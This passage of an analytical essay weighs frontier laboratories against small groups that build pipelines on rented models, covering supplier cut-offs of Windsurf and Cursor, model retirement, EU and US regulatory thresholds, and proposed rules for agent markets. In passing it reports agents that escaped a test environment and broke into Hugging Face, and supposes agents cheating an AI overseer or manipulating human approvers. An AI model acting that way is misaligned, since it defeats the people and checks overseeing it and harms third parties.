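4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 16 times.

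This resembles the revision loop of a pipeline, except that the network is trained to improve its own answers. It runs the same two layers on every pass, so extra passes add computation but no parameters.

The result is much narrower than the comparison with large models suggests. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) explains that developers train such networks from scratch on the competition's own tasks. The network also relies on a learned set of numbers for each task. The Tiny Recursive Model can do only the kind of puzzle it was trained on, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro can also write a program or summarise a contract. The small model's advantage on puzzles didn't last either, as Poetiq's official score on ARC-AGI-2 was almost seven times as high two months after the model's own paper.

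Small groups could still use the approach for jobs with a fixed format and clear right answers. The earlier model that Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified learned from only about 1,000 examples, and an insurer might have that many correctly settled claims of one type. A pipeline could then call the trained network as a tool. But the network couldn't read a customer's letter or explain a decision, so the insurer would still need a language model for that.

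## What can laboratories withhold from those who build on their models?

A small group that rents a model from a laboratory depends on the laboratory's continued consent. The laboratory can close the group's account, make it wait for a new model, block some uses, charge more for outside harnesses, or retire the model that the group built on. It can also keep its best model for its own research. For a group that wants to be first, a delay of a few months can do as much harm as a closed account, though closed accounts attract the most attention.

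### Cutting off a customer

In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew nearly all its Claude 3.x models from the coding tool Windsurf, with less than a week's notice. Bloomberg had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed the planned purchase was the main reason. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

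Windsurf protested that it had always been willing to pay. It kept some capacity through other companies that serve Claude, but not enough to meet demand, and it stopped offering these models directly to free and trial users. Those users could still supply their own API key, a code that identifies the account Anthropic should bill. Windsurf also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Gemini was an immediate substitute, although Anthropic had a better reputation for programming.

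OpenAI cut off the code editor Cursor more slowly. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and that OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would get no new models during that period.

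OpenAI said that it didn't trust Cursor's new owner. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The violation was distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). The worry was reasonable, because a popular coding tool collects many model outputs that its owner could train on. The market research firm IDC (2026) emphasised the commercial side, arguing that OpenAI was strengthening its own coding agent, Codex, by removing a leading alternative harness for its models.

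OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November, it extended that access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the agreement adds protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. The companies haven't explained how those protections work. They also haven't disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The reversal counts somewhat against IDC's reading, because Grok Build still competes with Codex.

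Windsurf and Cursor both kept their access to their suppliers' models while competing with those suppliers' own coding agents for some time, and had problems with it only when a supplier's rival was buying them. So neither case shows a laboratory cutting off an independent group because its system was too good. But the cases make it riskier for a downstream developer to sell itself to a laboratory's rival, since the buyer may not get the models that made the product work.

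### Waiting for the newest model

The American Bazaar (2025) reports that Windsurf had also lacked direct access to Claude 4 on its release day, while its competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it.

Cursor waited longer for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, and 90 days later it announced the agreement that brought the model to Grok Build. Some users may have reached Astra sooner with their own API keys, since IDC expected supported models to keep working that way. Among groups trying to set records, Poetiq stayed ahead for 21 days and Land for 59, so either would have missed its chance if it had waited 90 days for the model it used.

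A staged release can delay small groups even when they have no dispute with the supplier. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. A delay of a few days does most groups little harm.

OpenAI held back Astra's hacking ability for longer. It rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber risk under its own safety framework and gave only a small group of testers access to the full ability. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, so two customers can run the same parameters and get different help.

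Repeated sampling doesn't get past a safeguard that blocks every attempt. Switching to another supplier doesn't help if every frontier laboratory blocks the same requests, and open-weight models lag further behind frontier models in hacking than in most other work.

This matters most in computer security, where outside teams did well with rented models in the AI Cyber Challenge. Pedhapati and colleagues already suspected that safety restrictions had lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score in Hacktron's tests. Such restrictions limit what a small security firm can do even when the laboratory's reasons have nothing to do with competition. Engadget reports, for example, that OpenAI slowed Astra's development after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

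### The price of an outside harness

Anthropic sells Claude by the token through its API and by monthly subscription, which can be much cheaper for people who use agents heavily. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves the subscription login for Anthropic's own applications. Companies that build products on Claude should use API keys. They may not offer a Claude login in their own software or send their users' requests through subscription accounts. They may include Claude Code in a product only if they leave it unmodified and each user pays Anthropic or a cloud provider directly. Anthropic says it may enforce these rules without notice.

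These terms restrict only the use of the cheaper subscription. A group can still run Claude in any harness if it pays the API price.

Anthropic has repeatedly confused developers about how far the restriction goes. In February 2026, it added a rule to its documentation against using subscription logins in any other product. After an outcry, it said that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex. It then announced that from 15 June, subscriptions would no longer cover other companies' agents, or programs that use its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. These would instead draw on a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, warned its users that the change would greatly raise costs for anyone who relied on agents.

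Suppose a subscription with the $100 credit covers agent work that would cost $500 at API prices. Under the new rule, the same work would have cost an extra $400 in an outside harness and nothing extra in Claude Code. With Anthropic's best models, competent harnesses score about the same, so that price difference could easily decide which one people use.

On 15 June, Anthropic paused the plan. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), third-party apps still draw on the subscription's limits. This seems to mean that users may connect their own subscriptions to some outside tools, but the tools' makers may not handle the login for them. A small company could build a product that relies on this arrangement, but Anthropic has already announced a price change once.

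### Retiring the old model

OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 and o3 for removal from its API on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after GPT-5 came out. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice, its usual period. Versions that customers have trained further stop working on the same day, so a group that paid to adapt GPT-5 to its own task has to repeat that work on another model.

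Retirement can also raise the price. For GPT-5 mini, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra as the replacement, at four times the price for input and two and a half times for output. Suppose a pipeline reads a billion tokens a month and writes 100 million:

| Model | Input | Output | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $250 | $200 | $450 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $100 | $50 | $150 |

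The group's bill more than triples with Terra and falls by two thirds with the cheaper Luna. To find out whether Luna is good enough, the group has to test it on the group's own task.

Google instead redirects requests for some retired models. From 1 December 2026, it sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's program keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost change. Huang and Yang built their Olympiad pipeline around Gemini 2.5 Pro, so nobody can now repeat their result through Google's ordinary API. The results of Land's puzzle solver may also become impossible to repeat, because one of its attempts uses Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic could retire as early as winter 2026–27.

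Retiring a model with six months' notice is more of a nuisance than a threat to a group that wants to be first, since the group usually moves to the newest model anyway. It does more harm to a firm that has a working system and doesn't want to change it. That firm can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

### What the laboratories keep for themselves

A laboratory can use a new model before releasing it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, which others can check without trusting OpenAI. The company warned that the manuscripts without them could contain errors. Outsiders could read the results but couldn't use the model to look for more. If "first" means first to prove a theorem, a group building on an older model starts at a disadvantage that better engineering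 may not remove.

The head start matters more if the model also speeds up AI research, because a laboratory could then use each model to build the next one sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. The 26% figure is self-reported and based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

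Even if we accept the 26%, it implies a modest speed-up. Suppose the share measures how long the work would have taken people, and Claude does its part instantly. The remaining 74% takes as long as before, so research runs 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude needs half as long as people would, the speed-up is only 1/(0.74 + 0.13), or about 1.15. To double the speed, Claude would have to take over at least half of the work. These estimates could be too low if Claude does the steps that hold up everything else, or too high if people give it work they would otherwise have skipped.

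Anthropic's system card from the same month, which describes its tests of a new model, reports no sustained twofold speed-up. This is also the company's own assessment, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. A laboratory that wants impressive numbers has less reason to invent a modest result, though Anthropic also has reasons to play down a result that could bring stricter rules.

A laboratory's advantage over outsiders comes from the difference between its private model and the best one they can rent. Suppose the private model makes research 1.35 times as fast and the best public model makes it 1.30 times as fast. After six months, the laboratory has done the equivalent of 8.1 months of unaided research and an otherwise identical outside group has done 7.8, a difference of about nine days. If outsiders had no comparable model, the difference would be 2.1 months. A laboratory therefore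 gains much more from a private model that is far better than anything on sale, or that it keeps to itself for a long time.

Laboratories' advantage from using their models privately could grow if each improvement helps produce the next. If a first improvement of 10% leads to a second of 5%, a third of 2.5% and so on, the total approaches 20%. If each improvement is larger than the last, progress keeps accelerating and outsiders may never catch up. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. On that evidence, private use currently gives laboratories a head start of weeks or months, and outsiders can recover some of it each time a laboratory releases a model.

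Laboratories would not need much more than that to be first. The leads that small groups have won also lasted weeks.

### What limits a supplier's power

When OpenAI announced the cut-off in August, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of the editor's traffic. He complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, but he expected little disruption. The 5% is Cursor's own figure, and Truell had reason to reassure customers, but Cursor lost very little because it had never depended on one laboratory. Anthropic promised at once to provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that Claude already handled a large share of the editor's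 use.

Changing models can be easy for a programmer. Each API request names a model, and TecAdmin advises developers to keep that name in one configuration value so they can change it in one line. Most code written for GPT-5 needs only a new model name to use its replacements, though some settings differ. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol rejects requests that turn reasoning off. Moving to another company's model can take more work if its API uses a different format. Common standards reduce that work. For example, a tool that follows the Model Context Protocol can work with models from different suppliers.

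Changing one line to switch models doesn't guarantee the same results. The best harness differs from model to model, and a verifier that catches one model's mistakes may miss another's, as Iyengar's data showed. A careful group therefore has to rerun its tests before trusting the new combination. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that several of Cursor's convenient features work only when Cursor supplies the model, so users who bring their own API keys lose them. A substitute also helps only if it is about as good as the model it replaces. Imbue's puzzle scores were much lower with weaker models.

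Laboratories also lose money when they turn customers away. At its average margin, Anthropic loses about 85 cents on each dollar of lost sales, after saving on computing. TechCrunch guessed, according to Clubic, that OpenAI changed its mind about Cursor partly because it wanted more revenue before going public, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The loss is smaller when chips are scarce, because a laboratory that can't serve all its customers can sell a dropped customer's capacity to another. Kaplan cited such a shortage when Anthropic cut off Windsurf.

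Some laboratories now also depend on the companies that own their customers. SpaceX rents computing capacity to other AI companies. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the startup Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month, and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic and Google have similar agreements with SpaceX, and Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month.

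That may explain why Anthropic treated two similar customers differently. It cut off Windsurf over a possible sale to OpenAI, but expanded its service to Cursor after Cursor's sale to SpaceX, which also owns a rival laboratory. Anthropic had less reason to offend SpaceX, which supplies it with chips. It may also have wanted to keep Claude's large share of Cursor's traffic. Most small groups have nothing comparable to bargain with.

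Small customers have some protection because they buy through standard accounts. OpenAI could cancel Cursor's deal because their custom contract had a clause about changes of ownership. Developers with ordinary API keys could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor, or reached them through Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock. A supplier would have to find and block each developer separately, and most are too small to be worth the effort.

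### Where the successful builders went

Cursor's sale to SpaceX began as a partnership in April 2026, when Cursor agreed to combine its editor with SpaceX's computing power. The agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, and in June SpaceX chose to buy. Cursor had many users and a product that ran on several laboratories' models, while SpaceX had the data centres and the Grok models. IDC thought that OpenAI's planned withdrawal gave SpaceX a stronger reason to combine Cursor's harness with Grok, and that combining them would also make co-training easier.

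Windsurf ended up in pieces. OpenAI's planned purchase fell through in July 2025, Google hired the company's leaders, and Cognition bought the rest.

OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant that Saad-Falcon and colleagues adapted to small models, began as Peter Steinberger's personal project and became popular within weeks. In February 2026, Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced that a foundation would look after the software. Anyone can still copy OpenClaw and connect it to another company's model, so the harness has stayed independent.

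Manus, a company with Chinese founders and headquarters in Singapore, sold a general-purpose agent that ran on other companies' models. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, and Chinese authorities opened a review of the deal. Manus's owners were willing to sell, but the review suggests that a laboratory may not always be able to complete such a purchase.

Far more of these well-known builders were bought or hired than stayed independent, but this doesn't show that the laboratories forced them out. Cursor's owners sold for $60 billion in shares before OpenAI withdrew anything. A price that high suggests that SpaceX couldn't easily have built the same product and won the same users by itself, which supports the pipeline view's claim that outsiders add something valuable.

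But a company that trains models may buy a small group that succeeds in this way, and acquire its harness, its users and its knowledge of the task. Famous companies are a biased sample, because a large buyer is most likely to notice them. A firm of ten people that checks insurance claims with a rented model could stay profitable and independent for years without appearing in the news.

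## Who controls AI development under each view?

If frontier laboratories build the first highly capable systems, governments will know whom to inspect, but those companies and their host countries will gain a great deal of power. If small groups build them, power will be more widely spread, but no government will have a list of the builders. Current law is written mostly for frontier laboratories.

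### If the laboratories build first

Few buyers can afford the computers that a laboratory needs for a frontier training run, so, as Davidson and colleagues explain, a government that tracked large stocks of AI chips could identify these runs and apply rules to them. It could require a licence before a run starts or an audit before the company releases the model. With perhaps a dozen firms to watch, an agency could afford to keep inspectors inside each one.

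Having so few firms also makes each of them powerful, and the host government shares that power. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary process for the US government to examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Three months later, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of policy groups complained that the government hadn't published the framework behind the process and objected to giving the federal government priority access confidentially. Early access could help officials repair government software before criminals get the same model. It could also let one country's security services use the model to find flaws in everyone else's software for a few weeks before its release. People outside the process couldn't tell which of these officials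 were doing.

Inspectors would also need to see models that a laboratory never sells. EU duties begin when a company places a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use in a process that is essential to a service the company provides to others. It is less clear whether the duties cover a model used only for research inside the laboratory, the case in which a private head start would matter most.

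### If many small groups build first

No company or government can easily withhold an ability that hundreds of groups can assemble for themselves, and nobody can easily inspect those groups. Ball's coding agent needed only an ordinary account with Anthropic. A regulator looking for large chip orders would not find such a group, and the group's payments for model access would look like any other customer's.

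Regulators also learn less from safety tests on the model. Davidson and colleagues describe LATS, an agent program that tries several next steps, evaluates them, and searches through the more promising ones. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with simple prompting on a set of programming exercises, although GPT-4 had used about ten times as much training compute. LATS used roughly 80 times as much inference compute as generating a single answer. Tests of GPT-3.5 alone would have underestimated what its users could soon do with it.

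Harmful abilities can grow in the same way. Davidson and colleagues mention an agent that researched a person online and drafted a phishing email to them, though it made several critical mistakes. Another research team connected a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals.

Suppose testers find that a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A group that makes 100 independent attempts and can recognise a success will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Hacking fits this calculation fairly well because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but it fits less well if the first failed attempt alerts the victim.

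### Many builders, few suppliers

Most small groups now rent their models from a few laboratories, so the laboratories can police how the groups use them. Each laboratory sets terms of use and can enforce them by reading requests, blocking some of them, or closing accounts. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor what customers send and receive, and respond to risky enhancements by restricting features or limiting how often a customer may call the model. A laboratory can take these steps within hours, while a legislature may need a year to pass a law.

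Suppliers can also cut off access to their models for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, OpenAI told Cursor that it would cut off access to its models because of a change of owner.

Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, argues that steering a model's behaviour is a way of governing the people who use it. His example is Anthropic's practice of training Claude on a list of principles, one at a time, with no explicit training in how to trade them off against each other. If the model then settles conflicts between principles in ways that nobody can inspect or directly control, Lazar considers this governing power illegitimate unless someone can show otherwise. For example, a model might refuse a security firm's request without the firm learning which principle decided the matter. The laboratory could answer part of Lazar's objection by publishing its rules and offering an appeal, but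 the firm would still have had no say in choosing those rules.

A supplier also sees only the requests that reach its own models. In Land's puzzle solver, Google and Anthropic saw only their own models' attempts, although OpenAI received all of them because its model was the judge. A group can hide more by splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and sending them to different companies. If the group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no supplier sees anything, and the group gives up only several months of progress.

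### What triggers legal duties

The EU's AI Act sorts models mainly by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic. According to the European Commission, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its maker must document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and tell developers who build on the model what it can and can't do. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its maker must also test it for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents, and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

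A firm that retrains somebody else's model may become the legal provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Most firms that exceed the threshold only have to document their own changes. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the firm must assess and reduce serious risks and notify the Commission, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains.

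These are high thresholds for a small group. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A third of that is nearly four times the compute used in Kimi K2.5's final training run.

California's frontier AI law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it reserves its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York and Illinois also use both compute and revenue. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training compute was below California's threshold, though OpenAI may have trained other models that exceed it.

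The table below converts the thresholds into dollars using the estimated cost of Kimi K2.5's final run, about $15 million for 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The true costs could be half or twice as much.

| Threshold | What it triggers | Cost of that much training |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU duties for general-purpose models | $260,000 |
| A third of Kimi K2.5's compute | EU duties for whoever retrains it | $5 million |
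| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | $26 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue | California's main duties | $260 million |

Compute is an imperfect guide to ability even for models used without a pipeline. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, yet its estimated compute is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, while GPT-5's is far above it. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

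The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no threshold. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Its one page concerns "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces. Each company is to:

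- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- bring in an independent outside auditor
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this

The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies later agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as TNOnline's *EUA* reports.

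Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) observes that the Accord's controls don't appear to reach the wider AI industry. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Accord, so it leaves out the companies that make the leading open-weight models as well as the people who build on them.

### A pipeline that ranks job applicants

Suppose three people in Lyon write a pipeline that sorts job applications. It has GPT-5.5 score each application 30 times, asks the model for reasons when the scores disagree, and gives the employer a ranked list. They don't change the model's parameters, so they add no training compute. Even if they spent $30 million on inference, twice the estimated cost of Kimi K2.5's final training run, their total would still be zero under both the one-third rule and California's compute test. The Accord would not apply to them.

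The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, but that power wouldn't help because it doesn't cover the software around them.

The three still have duties under a different part of the AI Act. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, OpenAI keeps the duties for the model, and whoever builds it into a product for the EU market takes on the duties for an AI system. Roughly, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions or recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) advise against applying the definition mechanically, but a pipeline that ranks people almost certainly meets it.

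The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so the three will have to manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and register the product in an EU database. That database will be a partial list of builders, covering only the listed uses.

Draft EU guidelines from May 2026 would block two obvious ways for the three to avoid the high-risk rules. The three couldn't split their pipeline into a "reader", a "scorer" and a "sorter" and claim that no component makes hiring decisions, because linked components that serve one high-risk purpose count as one system (Faegre Drinker, 2026). They also couldn't avoid the rules by forbidding use in hiring in their terms of service while advertising the product to recruiters (Open Legal Blog Archive, *High-risk AI system guidance published*, 2026).

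Customers can become responsible too. If the three sold a general document sorter and an employer turned it into a hiring tool, the employer might become the provider of the modified system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the original supplier may then have to help with the employer's compliance. CERRE also finds agents hard to classify because their intended purpose is difficult to define. Ball's agent, for instance, could be used both to edit a computer game and to sort applications.

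Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, the main limits on a small builder are the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. That duty already applies to a company that puts a rented model into a customer chatbot, an example in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

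The legal duties on an AI system depend on its use, not its capability. A clumsy hiring tool is subject to more duties than a pipeline that finds software flaws better than any laboratory's product, unless someone puts that pipeline to a use listed in the law. The laws that do set duties by capability apply only to models, not to the pipelines built from them.

Ordinary liability law has no size threshold, so it could apply to small groups everywhere. In the United States, a new Super Intelligence Force of senior officials is considering how far existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, according to Baker Botts. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a small group may have little money to pay damages.

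### Leaving a margin for later pipelines

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers test a model's safety using the best tools, prompts and agent software available. Even then, developers should treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may invent a better method later. They could add a safety buffer by restricting a model before it reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. Anthropic did something similar in 2023. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and considered the danger threshold reached once the model had passed half of the tasks.

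The CORE-Bench results support the advice about better tools, because testers using only the researchers' standard harness would have missed almost half of what Claude Opus 4.5 could do in Claude Code.

The buffer is harder to defend, because nobody knows how large it should be. Davidson and colleagues list as an open question whether the total gain from later enhancements has any ceiling. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts would pass Anthropic's 10% test, yet 100 attempts would give it the 87% chance of success calculated above. Lowering the threshold to 1% would catch that model but miss one that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, which would have a 92% chance of success over 500 attempts. A large enough buffer would stop companies from releasing models that are harmless in practice, and users would lose access to them to guard against pipelines that may never exist.

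Davidson and colleagues think a smaller buffer may be enough if the developer watches how customers use the model and steps in when the model's abilities grow. Developers can do this with rented models but not with open-weight models, so open-weight models need the largest buffer. A cautious company would therefore keep more of its models behind an API, which would leave small groups more dependent on the laboratories.

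### Rules for markets of agents

Tomašev and colleagues start from the possibility that general ability will appear in a network with no single builder. They therefore want to regulate dealings between agents as well as the agents themselves. Their proposal combines market rules, minimum standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside law, in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses. A high-stakes job might go like this:

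1. The owner registers the agent under a cryptographic identity that is tied to the owner's legal name.
2. The agent deposits money before it may accept the job.
3. It works in a sandbox, an environment separated from the open internet, and reaches outside data only through monitored gateways.
4. An independent AI overseer checks the agent's conduct. If it finds malice or negligence, the deposit goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool.
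5. If activity in the market speeds up abnormally, automatic circuit breakers slow it down or stop it.

The register would supply the missing list of builders, and tamper-proof logs would let investigators trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents or refuse to cover them.

Tomašev and colleagues point out several weaknesses themselves. The market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets them do so can also let something dangerous out. Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents can undercut careful ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate. The people who approve important actions may not keep up with the volume, or a capable system may manipulate them.

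The deposits also work badly when checks are weak. Suppose an agent gains $1,000 by cheating, and loses the gain and its deposit if the overseer catches it. If the overseer catches half of all cheating, a deposit of just over $1,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average. If it catches only a tenth, the deposit has to exceed $9,000. A large company can easily leave $9,000 tied up in each of a hundred jobs, but a group of three probably can't. Weak checks would therefore push even honest small groups out of the market.

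The most serious difficulty is that whoever runs the register, the overseers and the circuit breakers can shut out any builder, a kind of control that a world of many builders was supposed to lack. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the network itself, could capture this machinery and disable it or turn it into a weapon. They call for ways to keep the people in charge accountable but don't specify any. Groups could also ignore the market and let their agents deal with each other over the ordinary internet, unless governments required banks, cloud companies and model suppliers to refuse unregistered agents. That requirement would return control to a few large firms.

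Legal responsibility is also hard to assign in a network that nobody designed. When several organisations develop a model together, EU rules usually treat the coordinator as the provider, according to Freshfields. But an undesigned network has no coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm responsible as a single legal person. But a firm has directors and assets, while a loose network of agents may have only its members' deposits.

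### Will pipelines spread the market or concentrate it?

Good pipelines could weaken the laboratories by letting cheap models compete with expensive ones. If a small firm can get frontier results from a model that costs a tenth as much, customers have less reason to pay a laboratory's prices, and the laboratory has less money for its next training run. Gundlach and colleagues, who found hundredfold differences in cost between harnesses, think this is conceivable, especially if harnesses stay cheap to make, but they consider greater concentration more likely.

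Gundlach and colleagues suspect that pipelines help expensive models more than cheap ones, though they say their own data can't establish this. If better harnesses added 5 points to a cheap model and 15 to an expensive one, they would widen the gap and make a large training budget more worthwhile. The other evidence is mixed. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gained more. For example, step-by-step prompting helped them more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. In Ramp's more recent results, however, weaker models tended to lose more when moved to a plain harness. Even two strong models can gain very different amounts from the same pipeline, as Hacktron's added 40 points to GPT-5.5 but only 3 to Claude Opus 4.8.

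Their next reason is that pipelines will become expensive as firms spend more inference compute on improving the designs and combine more models for longer tasks. The basic harness hasn't become expensive yet. Mini-SWE-agent has about 200 lines of code, and Poetiq spent $40,000 on hardware. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues found much better settings for small models by using frontier models as advisers than by choosing changes at random. If this kind of automated search becomes the normal way to design a harness, laboratories will have a price advantage. At the average margin that Tom's Hardware calculated for Anthropic, a search that costs an outsider $100,000 would cost Anthropic about $15,000. The forecast is reasonable, but so far it has little direct evidence.

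Gundlach and colleagues also expect laboratories to gain from co-training a model with its own harness. Few outsiders can afford to train a large model around their own harness, and each new model might work worse in an outsider's harness than the last. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to Apple's ability to favour its own applications in its App Store. As evidence, they cite the unusually good performance of Claude models in Claude Code, though they don't claim it proves the point. Later tests mostly found that laboratories' harnesses and independent ones scored about the same. The mechanism is plausible, and a laboratory could use it more whenever it chose, but it doesn't seem to give laboratories much of a lead on ordinary programming tasks now.

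Harnesses are also hard to keep secret. Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's software in March 2026. Gundlach and colleagues note that a leaked harness is much less useful if it closely fits one model. A leak of one that works well with any model can improve many competitors' products. Co-training would therefore protect a laboratory from imitators as well as improve its product.

Regulation could also concentrate the market. The Accord mentions that its steps might one day become law. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that this would favor the six signatories, which already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, while smaller companies and makers of open-weight models would have to pay to set these up from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise warned against companies that use safety concerns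 to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. His agency is also investigating several of the same companies, so he isn't arguing against oversight of them.

How much a law based on the Accord would burden small groups depends on whom it covers. A group of three has no board of directors from which to form a committee, and an outside audit could cost more than its product earns. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt the group from both requirements, but regulators would then have no record that it exists. A short registration form for anyone who sells an agent above some tested level of ability would cost much less than an audit. Regulators would then have to test whole systems, including the harness, and retest them whenever the harness or the model changed.
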